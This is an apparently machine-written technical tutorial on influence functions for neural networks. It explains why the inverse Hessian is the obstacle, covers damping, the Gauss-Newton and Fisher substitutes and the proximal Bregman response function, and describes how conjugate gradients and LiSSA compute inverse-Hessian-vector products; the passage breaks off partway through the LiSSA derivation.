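# Approximating the inverse Hessian for influence functions in large neural networks

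## What does an influence function compute, and why is the inverse Hessian the obstacle?

An influence function estimates how a fitted model would change if one of its data points were given slightly more or less weight. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s and 1980s as a diagnostic for small models; one early paper, by Cook and Weisberg, dealt with 24 data points and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it into machine learning, where the model may be a neural network trained on millions of images or sentences. They used it to study which training examples led to a particular output (the output and its input together are called the query), and so to find mislabeled training examples and explain a classifier's mistakes. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence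 Functions*, computed influence scores for language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

Most of the difficulty in computing an influence function comes from the inverse of the Hessian. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, with one row and one column for every parameter, so a model with 10 parameters has a Hessian with 100 entries. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports that the exact calculation is still infeasible for large language models, so researchers use approximations. These differ in what they leave out, so it helps to see first what the inverse does in the formula.

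### Deriving the formula

Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, a long list of numbers, and $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss, which measures how badly the model does on training example $z$. Training on $n$ examples looks for the parameters $\theta^\star$ that minimize the average loss

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta).$$

At the minimum the gradient (the vector of slopes, one per parameter) is zero. Now give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, so that the training objective becomes $J(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta)$. The minimum shifts to a new point $\theta(\epsilon)$, and the gradient of the new objective is zero there:

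$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

This equation holds for every small $\epsilon$, so the derivative of its left side with respect to $\epsilon$ is zero too. Differentiating $\nabla J$ along the moving minimum gives the Hessian $H$ times the velocity $d\theta/d\epsilon$. Differentiating the other term gives $\nabla L(z,\theta)$ plus a piece with a factor $\epsilon$, which vanishes at $\epsilon = 0$. What remains is $H\,d\theta/d\epsilon + \nabla L(z,\theta^\star) = 0$, or

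$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^\star).$$

This is how the parameters respond. To get from there to the query, pick a number $f(\theta)$ that describes the output of interest, such as the loss on a test image or the log-probability of a sentence. By the chain rule, $f$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{df}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -\,\nabla f(\theta^\star)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^\star).$$

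Setting $\epsilon = 1/n$ estimates the effect of adding a second copy of $z$ to the training set, and setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ estimates the effect of deleting $z$.

A one-parameter example shows the size of the error. The model is a single number $\theta$, with loss $\tfrac12(\theta - x)^2$ on data point $x$, so the best $\theta$ is the average of the data and $H$ equals 1. Suppose ten data points average 5 and one of them is 16. The gradient for that point is $5 - 16 = -11$, so the formula predicts that adding a second copy raises the average by $11/10 = 1.1$. The true new average is $66/11 = 6$, an increase of 1.0. The formula overestimates the increase by 10% because it extrapolates linearly from an infinitesimal change.

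Papers differ on whether the influence score includes a minus sign. If $f$ is a loss, a positive value of $\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\nabla L$ means that giving $z$ more weight lowers the loss and deleting $z$ raises it. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) defines the score by the effect of deletion, so its score has no minus sign. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses the opposite convention, in which a positive score predicts that giving the example more weight raises $f$. The sections below omit the minus sign.

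### What the derivation assumes

Two steps need conditions that neural networks rarely meet. Dividing by $H$ requires $H$ to be invertible, which Koh and Liang ensure by assuming that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, like a bowl with a single lowest point. The derivation also assumes that training reached that point, where the gradient is zero. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights satisfies both conditions. Koh and Liang trained such a model on handwritten digits, then deleted training images and retrained it. For the 500 images with the largest predicted effects, the predicted and actual changes matched closely.

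A large network usually has many equally good minima, and its parameters can often move in some direction without changing the training loss. $H$ then has a zero eigenvalue and no inverse. Developers also stop training early, to save money or to avoid overfitting, and away from a minimum $H$ can have negative eigenvalues.

Because of these failures, influence scores can differ from the results of leave-one-out retraining, in which the experimenter deletes an example and trains again. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that the two matched well for logistic regression but poorly for a small neural network. The mismatch arises partly because a network retrained from scratch settles in a different minimum, and partly because a half-trained network keeps changing with further training in ways unrelated to the deleted example.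 Bae and colleagues concluded that the scores approximate a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function, which the next section defines.

Koh and Liang had a better result, a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss, but their network had only 2,616 parameters. They also retrained it for 30,000 steps starting from the already trained parameters. That removes the first source of mismatch, so the 0.86 is weak evidence of how accurate the predictions would be for retraining from scratch.

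### Why nobody forms the matrix

Even where the inverse exists, a large network's Hessian is too big to store or invert directly. A model with one billion parameters has a Hessian with $10^{18}$ entries. At 4 bytes each, they take up 4 exabytes, compared with 4 gigabytes for the parameters. Inverting a matrix with $p$ rows takes on the order of $p^3$ operations, here $10^{27}$, which would take a machine that performs $10^{18}$ operations per second about 32 years. Koh and Liang's logistic regression had 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian fits in about 250 megabytes.

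The formula uses $H^{-1}$ only through its product with a gradient, which offers a way around the storage problem. Multiplying $H$ itself by a vector takes little compute. The Hessian-vector product (HVP) $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$, so we can approximate it without forming $H$ by computing the gradient at $\theta + \delta v$ and at $\theta - \delta v$ for a small step $\delta$, subtracting, and dividing by $2\delta$. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) does this for language models with up to 100 billion parameters. Each product takes two gradient computations plus a little vector arithmetic. The paper reports typical errors of about $10^{-5}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and about $10^{-2}$ in the 16-bit format common in large training runs.

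Automatic differentiation, the technique software uses to compute gradients, gives $Hv$ without a finite step. Since $v$ is constant, $Hv$ is the gradient of the scalar $\nabla J(\theta)^\top v$, so the software differentiates twice and again never builds $H$. A benchmark on ICLR Blogposts timed this on two image networks and the language model BERT. In JAX, computing $Hv$ took two to three times as long as computing a gradient. In PyTorch, it took four to five times as long for two of the three models, probably because PyTorch's functions for computing it were still immature.

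An HVP multiplies a vector by $H$, but the influence formula needs the inverse-Hessian-vector product (iHVP), $H^{-1}v$. Iterative solvers such as LiSSA find it by solving the linear system $Hx = v$ for $x$, using only repeated HVPs. Grosse and colleagues note that LiSSA often needs thousands of iterations, each of which takes at least as much compute as a gradient. Granziol and Juarev measured 22 seconds for one HVP on a 32-billion-parameter model, with a batch of 80 on eight GPUs. At that speed, a thousand HVPs would take about six hours.

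### Solving once per query

The number of such solves depends on the order of multiplication. The score is $q^\top H^{-1} g_i$, where $q = \nabla f(\theta^\star)$ is the query gradient and $g_i$ is the gradient of training example $i$. Computing $H^{-1}g_i$ first takes one solve per training example. But $H$ is symmetric, so the score also equals $(H^{-1}q)^\top g_i$. Koh and Liang therefore solve once per query for $s = H^{-1}q$ and then take the dot product of $s$ with each training gradient. Ten queries against a million training examples need ten solves instead of a million. According to Grosse and colleagues, this ordering is one of the main computational advantages of influence functions over retraining the model with altered data.

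An influence calculation needs one inverse-Hessian solve per query and one training gradient per candidate example, and a faster solver does nothing to reduce the work of computing the gradients. Searching a whole pretraining corpus means running the model forward and backward over all of it. Grosse and colleagues estimate that this costs as much as pretraining, which was millions of dollars for the models of 2023, and a naive search would repeat it for every query. Saving the gradients for reuse is also difficult, because one gradient of a billion-parameter model takes up 4 gigabytes and a million of them take up 4 petabytes. *LoRIF* (2026) treats the per-example gradients as a bottleneck separate from the curvature. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, which summarizes the work by Grosse and colleagues, says the two computations together had limited earlier influence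 calculations to models with hundreds of millions of parameters.

### Damping, and a two-parameter example

Suppose a model has two parameters, with coordinates along the eigenvectors of $H$, and the eigenvalues are 10 and 0.1. Each eigenvalue measures how sharply the loss curves along its eigenvector, so the loss curves steeply in the first direction and only slightly in the second. Let the query gradient and the training gradient both be $(1, 1)$.

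The plain dot product of the two gradients is 2, with each direction contributing 1. The inverse Hessian divides each contribution by that direction's eigenvalue, which gives 1/10 + 1/0.1 = 0.1 + 10 = 10.1, so almost the whole score comes from the flat direction. Koh and Liang describe this effect as resistance from the other training examples. Moving the parameters along a steep direction would raise the loss on those examples, which holds the parameters in place. Along a flat direction there is little resistance, so one example can move the parameters a long way.

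Dividing by the eigenvalues also makes the score unstable when an eigenvalue is close to zero. If the eigenvalue in the low-curvature direction were 0.001 instead of 0.1, the score would be 1,000.1, and at zero it would be undefined. Practitioners therefore add a positive number $\lambda$, called the damping, to every eigenvalue before inverting, which replaces $H$ with $H + \lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the score in the example is 1/10.1 + 1/0.2, or about 5.1, of which 5.0 comes from the low-curvature direction.

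| Damping λ | Steep direction (eigenvalue 10) | Flat direction (eigenvalue 0.1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.100 | 9.09 | 9.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.099 | 5.00 | 5.10 |
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Damping has little effect along the steep direction but almost entirely determines the result along the flat one. Besides making the inversion numerically stable, it changes what the score estimates. Bae and colleagues point out that damping is equivalent to adding a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta^\star\rVert^2$ to the training objective. A damped score therefore estimates how the model would respond if its parameters were penalized for moving away from their trained values, and a larger $\lambda$ keeps them closer to those values.

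Curvature can't be ignored because it changes the ranking of training examples, rather than just rescaling every score by the same factor. Suppose another training example has gradient $(3, 0)$. Its dot product with the query gradient is 3, compared with 2 for the original example, but its damped influence is 3/10.1, or about 0.3, compared with 5.1 for the original. The new example has the higher damped influence only when the damping exceeds 9.8, which is close to the largest eigenvalue.

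Koh and Liang trained logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, then left the inverse Hessian out of the influence score for a test image of a 7. Every training 7 came out as helpful and every training 1 as harmful, because pixel values are never negative. In fact, many of the harmful training images were 7s.

### Measuring whether the scores are right

Checking scores against leave-one-out retraining takes one new model per example, and a single example's effect can be small next to the random variation between training runs. Most recent work instead uses the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced for comparing attribution methods of any kind. It works with groups of examples. One draws $m$ random subsets $S_1, \ldots, S_m$ of the training set, all of the same size, trains a model on each, and records the query output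 $f$ of each model. The attribution method supplies a forecast for each subset by adding up the scores $\tau_i$ of the examples in it, with signs arranged so that a higher sum forecasts a higher output. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the two lists:

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{f(\theta^\star(S_j))\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\sum_{i \in S_j}\tau_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big).$$

Papers report the average over many queries. An LDS of 1 means that the method put the retrained models in exactly the right order, and 0 means that its order was no better than chance. If a method forecasts 4, 1 and −1 for three subsets and the actual outputs are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, it ranks the top one correctly and swaps the other two, so its LDS is 0.5. Only order counts, so a method whose scores are all ten times too large gets the same LDS. Adding up scores is also an assumption, but influence functions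 already make it, because a first-order estimate treats the effect of a group as the sum of the effects of its members.

Each retrained model supplies only one point in the correlation, so three models are weak evidence. Park and colleagues consider 100 to 500 models enough. Randomness in training increases the number needed, because two models trained on the same subset with different random seeds give different outputs, and the quantity to predict is their average. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, trained several models on each of 100 subsets, each containing half of the training data. For the small language model GPT-2, this meant 1,000 fine-tuned models. On two small image-classification tasks, they found that dropping the low-curvature directions from the solution lowered the LDS markedly, so low-curvature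 directions, like the flat one that dominates the two-parameter example, carry information in trained networks too.

An LDS evaluation is therefore feasible for small models and for fine-tuning, but not for pretraining models with tens of billions of parameters. Grosse and colleagues instead checked their approximation against the proximal Bregman response function, and left open how well that function captures the effects of training.

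## What can replace the Hessian, and what does the replacement leave out?

Grosse and colleagues replaced the Hessian of their 52-billion-parameter model with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which includes the curvature of the loss function but omits the curvature of the network. For the usual loss functions, this matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so any positive damping makes it invertible, even if training stopped early. The size of the omitted part depends on the network and on how well it fits its data.

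### Splitting the Hessian in two

To compute the loss on a training example, the network turns the input $x_i$ into a vector of outputs $u_i(\theta)$, and the loss function $\ell(u_i, y_i)$ then compares those outputs with the label $y_i$. In a classifier or language model, the outputs are logits, raw scores that the softmax function converts into probabilities.

By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is $M_i^\top e_i$, where $M_i$ is the Jacobian, the table of first derivatives with one row per output and one column per parameter, and $e_i = \nabla_u \ell$ is the output error. For squared error, $e_i$ is the output minus the target. For softmax cross-entropy, the loss that language models train on, it is the predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 at the correct label and 0 elsewhere.

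Both $M_i$ and $e_i$ depend on the parameters, so the product rule gives two terms when we differentiate again:

$$H = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i M_i^\top C_i M_i}_{G} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_k e_{ik}\,\nabla^2 u_{ik}}_{R}.$$

$C_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ contains the curvature of the loss, and the remainder $R$ contains the curvature of each network output, multiplied by the error on that output.

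$G$ has no negative eigenvalues when the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are. For any direction $v$ in parameter space, $v^\top G v$ is the average of $(M_i v)^\top C_i (M_i v)$, where $M_i v$ is the rate at which the outputs change as the parameters move along $v$. Convexity means that $C_i$ has no negative eigenvalues, so none of these terms can be negative. For softmax cross-entropy, each term is the variance of the logit changes under the model's predicted probabilities. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) gives an equivalent definition of $G$ as the exact Hessian of the loss when the network is replaced with its linear approximation around the current parameters.

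Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, give a two-weight network in which $R$ is easy to see. Its output is $u = w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and sets negative ones to zero. Let $x = 1$, let both weights equal 1, and let the loss be $\tfrac12(u-y)^2$. The output is 1. If the target is also 1, the error is zero and

$$H = G = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

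If the target is 0, the error is 1. $G$ stays the same, but now

$$R = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and $H$ has eigenvalues 3 and −1, while $G$ has 2 and 0. The negative eigenvalue belongs to the direction in which one weight rises and the other falls by the same amount. Moving that way shrinks the product of the weights, slowly at first and then faster, so the loss curves downward. To first order the output does not change at all, so $G$ has zero curvature there. With damping of 0.1, inverting $G$ multiplies a gradient's component in that direction by 10, whereas inverting $H$ multiplies it by about −1.1, which reverses its sign.

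### When the remainder is small or harmless

$R$ is zero when the output errors are zero. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, prove a bound on the difference between $H$ and $G$ that shrinks with the total size of the errors and reaches zero when the model fits every example perfectly. Fitting every example perfectly is a stronger condition than reaching a minimum of the training loss, where the gradients average to zero over the training set but the errors on individual examples may still be large. A language model cannot have zero error on fresh text, because several words could plausibly follow most sentences.

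The errors can also cancel. If the labels for a given input occur about as often as the model predicts, the errors average to about zero over the labels, and so does their contribution to $R$. Kunstner and colleagues note that this requires a model that can represent the true distribution of labels and enough data to find it.

For networks with piecewise-linear activation functions such as ReLU, $R$ is zero within each layer. In the two-weight network, the diagonal entries of $R$ are zero whatever the target is, because the output is linear in each weight when the other is fixed. Between layers, $R$ can be nonzero, as the off-diagonal entries show. For a ReLU network, a method that ignores all curvature between layers, as K-FAC does, therefore loses nothing more by starting from $G$ instead of the Hessian. The two-weight network is a counterexample to Martens's claim that the whole Hessian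 equals $G$ for such networks. With smooth activation functions such as tanh, $R$ can also be nonzero within a layer.

In theory, the remainder is also small in very wide networks. With suitable initialization and a small learning rate, the outputs of a wide enough network stay close to linear in the parameters throughout training, so $\nabla^2 u_{ik}$ is close to zero.

Martens had practical reasons to prefer $G$ even where $R$ is large. Positive and negative curvature from different examples cancel in the Hessian but cannot cancel in $G$, so a small sample of the data gives a steadier estimate of $G$. He also argued that the network's own curvature changes sign often and is a poor guide over longer distances. These arguments concern training, where a step can be too long. They matter less for influence functions, which measure the effect of an infinitesimal change. Hong and colleagues similarly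 argue that $R$ can add positive or negative curvature, and that discarding it may discard useful information. They also measured how the substitution affects attribution accuracy, which a later section covers.

### The Fisher matrix, and why it equals G

$G$ is still an average of products of Jacobians, and a Jacobian for a language model has one row for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary. The Fisher matrix gives the same result from ordinary gradients. For each input, draw a label $\hat y$ from the model's own predicted probabilities, compute the gradient of its log-probability, and multiply that gradient by its own transpose. The Fisher matrix is the average of these outer products:

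$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i)}\Big[\nabla \log p_\theta(\hat y \mid x_i)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(\hat y \mid x_i)^\top\Big].$$

For softmax cross-entropy, let $p$ be the vector of predicted probabilities and $\hat{\mathbf y}$ the vector with a 1 at the sampled label. The gradient of the sampled label's log-probability is $M_i^\top(\hat{\mathbf y} - p)$. Averaged over labels drawn from $p$, its outer product is $M_i^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{\mathbf y})\,M_i$, where $\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{\mathbf y}) = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$. Differentiating the cross-entropy twice with respect to the logits gives the same matrix, $C_i = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, whatever the true label is, so the Fisher matrix $F$ equals the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$.

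Martens shows that $G = F$ holds more generally, whenever the loss is the negative log-probability under an exponential-family distribution and the network's outputs are that distribution's natural parameters. This includes squared error. The softmax has to count as part of the loss, because treating it as the last layer of the network changes the split between $G$ and $R$, and $G$ may then not equal $F$.

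A language model makes one prediction per token (a word or word fragment), and programmers often average the loss over the tokens in a training sequence. Grosse and colleagues stress that here the loss must be the sum, because the equality requires the negative log-probability of the tokens under the model. Averaging over $T$ tokens divides $G$ by $T$, but it also divides every gradient by $T$ and hence every outer product by $T^2$. For a sequence of 512 tokens, the outer products would be 512 times too small relative to $G$.

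The other complication is that the label at each position in the curvature calculation is a token sampled from the model's prediction, although the model reads the real training text. If the text is "the cat sat", the model may sample "ran" after "the cat". The gradient at that position then uses "ran" as the label, but the model still reads "the cat sat" when it predicts the next token. Grosse and colleagues point out that this is the correct way to estimate $G$. Feeding the sampled tokens back in would estimate a different matrix, the Fisher matrix of the model as a distribution over whole texts.

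### The empirical Fisher

The empirical Fisher uses the training labels, whose gradients already exist, instead of sampled labels. For a classifier with one logit and two possible labels, each example contributes $M_i^\top M_i$ times a weight that depends on the probability $p$ that the model gives the correct label. This weight is $p(1-p)$ in $G$ and the squared error, $(1-p)^2$, in the empirical Fisher.

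| Probability of the correct label | Weight in G and in the Fisher matrix | Weight in the empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

The empirical Fisher gives too much weight to examples that the model gets wrong and too little to those it gets right, by a factor of 99 in the last row. The difference is sharper with squared error, where the weight in $G$ is always 1 and the weight in the empirical Fisher is the squared residual. If the model fits the data perfectly, $G$ equals the Hessian but the empirical Fisher is zero.

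Kunstner and colleagues call the name "empirical Fisher" a "fateful historical misnomer", because the matrix uses labels from the data and so is not a sampling estimate of the Fisher matrix $F$. Some statisticians also use the name for $F$ itself. The two matrices converge at the minimum if the model can represent the true distribution and has seen enough data. Good performance does not guarantee that they are close. In their logistic regression examples, the empirical Fisher was close to $F$ when the model's assumptions held and could be badly wrong when they did not. The models that violated the assumptions still classified at least 85% of points correctly, compared with 73% for the model that met them.

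They also used each matrix to rescale gradient steps on small linear problems, which involves multiplying a gradient by an inverse curvature matrix, as in an influence score. The empirical Fisher worked well on one classification dataset, but on a regression dataset it could produce steps nearly opposite to those from the Fisher matrix.

Methods designed to save computation still use the empirical Fisher because, as Martens notes, it takes almost no extra computation once the training gradients exist, and an influence search has to compute those gradients regardless. Its rank is also at most the number of examples, which makes it easier to handle. Kunstner and colleagues reply that a single sampled label per example gives an unbiased estimate of the Fisher matrix and takes no more computation than the empirical Fisher does from scratch. They suspect people avoid this estimate mostly because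 software libraries lack convenient implementations. In an influence calculation, the true Fisher does require an extra backward pass over the data used to estimate the curvature, but this adds little computation if that sample is much smaller than the corpus.

The empirical Fisher may work well in training because it adapts the optimizer's steps to gradient noise. If so, its success there is poor evidence that it measures curvature well enough for influence scores.

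### The question that damped Gauss-Newton influence answers

So far $G$ has been an approximation to $H$. Bae and colleagues turned this around and asked what problem has $(G + \lambda I)^{-1}$ as its exact answer. Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters at the end of training, whether or not training converged. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) is the solution of

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} D_i\big(u_i(\theta),\, u_i(\theta^s)\big) \;+\; \epsilon\, L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^s\rVert^2,$$

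where $D_i$ is the Bregman divergence of the loss,

$$D_i(u, u^s) = \ell(u, y_i) - \ell(u^s, y_i) - \nabla_u \ell(u^s, y_i)^\top (u - u^s).$$

The divergence measures how far the loss at $u$ lies above its tangent line at the trained model's output $u^s$. Replacing the training loss with this divergence penalizes changes to the model's predictions on the training set. For squared error, the divergence is $\tfrac12\lVert u - u^s\rVert^2$. For softmax cross-entropy, the label cancels, leaving the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new predicted probabilities. Bae and colleagues describe this replacement as training on the model's own predictions instead of the labels.

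The middle term gives the example of interest its extra weight $\epsilon$, as before, and the last term is the damping penalty.

The derivation from the previous section now goes through without its awkward assumptions. At $\epsilon = 0$ the trained parameters minimize this objective, because the divergence and the penalty are both zero there and cannot be negative. We therefore need only the second derivatives at $\theta^s$. The divergence has the same output curvature $C_i$ as the original loss, but its gradient with respect to the outputs is $\nabla_u\ell(u) - \nabla_u\ell(u^s)$, which is zero at $u = u^s$. That gradient plays the part of the output errors that multiply the network's curvature in $R$, so $R$ drops out exactly. The penalty adds $\lambda I$, and

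$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^s).$$

The two-weight network with target 0 has not converged, and the Hessian of the original loss has a negative eigenvalue. The Bregman objective penalizes outputs far from 1, and its curvature matrix is $G$.

### Where the gap to retraining comes from

Bae and colleagues used this objective to measure how much each cause contributes to the mismatch with leave-one-out retraining. They trained a network and deleted 20 random training examples one at a time. For each deletion they computed a chain of solutions that leads from full retraining to the influence estimate, changing one thing at each link:

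1. The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original random initialization and retraining from the trained parameters.
2. The proximity gap comes from adding the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$.
3. The non-convergence gap comes from replacing the training loss with the Bregman divergence.
4. The linearization error comes from replacing the PBRF with its first-order approximation.
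5. The solver error comes from computing that approximation with the iterative solver LiSSA.

They measured each link as the average distance between the two networks' outputs on the training data. Output scales differ between tasks, so the numbers below are comparable only within a row.

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
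| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps account for nearly all of the discrepancy in every neural network tested. The transformer, which is the most similar to a modern language model, has the largest linearization error relative to the other terms, about a sixth of its proximity gap. It had only 256 hidden dimensions and trained for 10 epochs, so it is weak evidence about large models.

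Predicted changes in test loss show the same pattern. On MNIST, the Pearson correlation between influence estimates and the results of retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 across five architectures, while the correlation with the PBRF ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. Rank correlations with the PBRF varied more, falling to 0.52 for LeNet, a small convolutional network. This variation matters because people mostly use influence scores to rank examples.

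More damping reduces the linearization and solver errors, since the parameters move less and the linear system is easier to solve, but it widens the proximity gap. In fully connected networks trained on a tenth of MNIST, the linearization error fell as the hidden layers widened from 16 to 8,192 units, as the theory of wide networks predicts, but rose sharply with the fraction of data deleted. The linear datamodeling score often compares models trained on random halves of the training set, so it tests influence functions well outside the range where a first-order estimate is most accurate.

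Bae and colleagues repeated some of the tests with the full Hessian in place of $G$. The rank correlation with the PBRF dropped on all four datasets, for example from 0.94 to 0.71 on a small regression task and from 0.92 to 0.88 on FashionMNIST. This is expected because the derivative of the PBRF contains $G$. It does not show that $G$ predicts retraining better, and neither version predicted retraining well.

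### Is the PBRF the right target?

Influence estimates agree with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) partly by construction, because the PBRF's derivative is the damped Gauss-Newton influence. A high correlation therefore shows that the linearization and the solver are accurate, but it is not evidence that a model trained without the example would behave as predicted. Because the PBRF describes changes close to the trained parameters, Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss strongly nonlinear events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits or a global rearrangement of the model's internal representations.

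The PBRF is well defined for networks with more parameters than data and for networks whose training stopped early, where the classical formula breaks down. Bae and colleagues regard the change that comes only from longer training as a nuisance, and argue that influence functions are more useful than retraining in that respect. They also show that the PBRF can be used to find influential and mislabeled examples. Researchers can compute the PBRF directly, by continuing to train from $\theta^s$ on the modified objective, and check a solver against the result.

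This defense is strongest for the non-convergence gap, since few people who ask about a training example want to know the effect of extra epochs. It is weaker for the proximity gap, because the practitioner chooses $\lambda$ and a different choice changes the question. It also does not help a developer who wants to know whether filtering documents from the pretraining corpus would have prevented a behavior. The answer depends on how a model trained from scratch would behave, which a good match to the PBRF does not show.

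## How do conjugate gradients and LiSSA compute the product without forming the matrix?

Both solvers turn the inversion into a minimization. Write $H_\lambda$ for the damped curvature matrix $H + \lambda I$, where $H$ may be the Hessian or the Gauss-Newton matrix that often replaces it, and $v$ for the query gradient. If every eigenvalue of $H_\lambda$ is positive, the iHVP $x = H_\lambda^{-1}v$ is the lowest point of the quadratic

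$$Q(x) = \tfrac12\, x^\top H_\lambda x - v^\top x,$$

because the gradient of $Q$ is $H_\lambda x - v$, which is zero exactly when $H_\lambda x = v$. Evaluating that gradient takes one HVP, so any method that goes downhill on $Q$ finds the iHVP without building the matrix.

### Conjugate gradients

Plain gradient descent on $Q$ often zigzags, because a step along one direction partly undoes an earlier step along another. Conjugate gradients (CG) chooses its directions so that this does not happen. It starts at $x = 0$ with a residual $r = v$ and a search direction $d = r$, then repeats four operations:

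1. Compute $H_\lambda d$, which takes one HVP.
2. Go to the lowest point of $Q$ along $d$ by adding $a\,d$ to $x$, where $a = r^\top r \,/\, d^\top H_\lambda d$.
3. Subtract $a\,H_\lambda d$ from the residual.
4. Form the next direction $d'$ by adding a multiple of $d$ to the new residual, chosen so that $d'^\top H_\lambda d = 0$.

In the earlier two-parameter example, with eigenvalues 10 and 0.1, damping 0.1 and $v = (1,1)$, CG reaches $(0.194, 0.194)$ after one iteration and the exact answer, $(0.099, 5)$, after two. With $p$ parameters it needs at most $p$ iterations, and Koh and Liang note that far fewer usually give a good approximation. They used CG as their reference solver for logistic regression and, with damping of 0.01, for their small convolutional network.

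The drawback of conjugate gradients is that each HVP covers the whole training set. Computing it on a mini-batch, a small random sample, would change $H_\lambda$ from one iteration to the next, but the formulas for $a$ and $d'$ assume that it stays the same. The new direction would then no longer be conjugate to the old ones, and the residual would no longer measure the true error. Wang and colleagues say that people usually prefer LiSSA for attribution because of this problem with noisy gradients.

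Negative eigenvalues cause a different failure. The two-weight network of the previous section, with target 0, has a Hessian eigenvalue of −1, and damping of 0.1 raises it only to −0.9. Along that eigenvector, $d^\top H_\lambda d$ is negative and $Q$ decreases without bound, so it has no minimum. The vector $H_\lambda^{-1}v$ still exists, but it is a saddle point of $Q$, and standard CG code stops when it detects negative curvature.

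In *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), CG on the Hessian of vision-language models repeatedly met negative curvature and stopped early. The models had about 2 billion parameters, and the influence calculation covered about 600 million of them. With limits of 10, 40 and 160 iterations, the largest influence score was 0.19, 0.35 and 3.31, respectively. The 10-iteration and 160-iteration runs had no training examples in common among their top ten, so the ranking depended on when the solver stopped.

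### LiSSA

LiSSA stands for "linear time stochastic second-order algorithm". Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan designed it for training generalized linear models, and Koh and Liang adapted it to influence functions by combining it with HVPs for arbitrary networks. It rests on the geometric series. For a number $a$ between 0 and 2,

$$\frac1a = 1 + (1-a) + (1-a)^2 + \cdots$$

The same identity, called the Neumann series, holds for a matrix whose eigenvalues all lie between 0 and 2. The eigenvalues of $H_\lambda$ may be in the thousands, so we multiply it by a small scaling factor $\alpha$ first:

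$$(\alpha H_\lambda)^{-1}v = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty}(I - \alpha H_\lambda)^i\, v.$$

Let $u_j$ be the sum of the first $j$ terms, with $u_0 = 0$. Each partial sum follows from the previous one:

$$u_j = v + (I - \alpha H_\lambda)\,u_{j-1}.$$

Each step takes one HVP, and $\alpha u_J$ estimates the iHVP after $J$ steps. Because $H$ enters each step only linearly, each step can use an independently drawn mini-batch instead of the full training set without biasing the average result. The user chooses the scaling factor $\alpha$, the batch size, the number of steps $J$ (also called the depth), and the number of independent repeats to average.

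Along an eigenvector with damped eigenvalue $h$, exact HVPs give

$$\alpha u_J = \frac{1 - (1-\alpha h)^J}{h}\,v,$$

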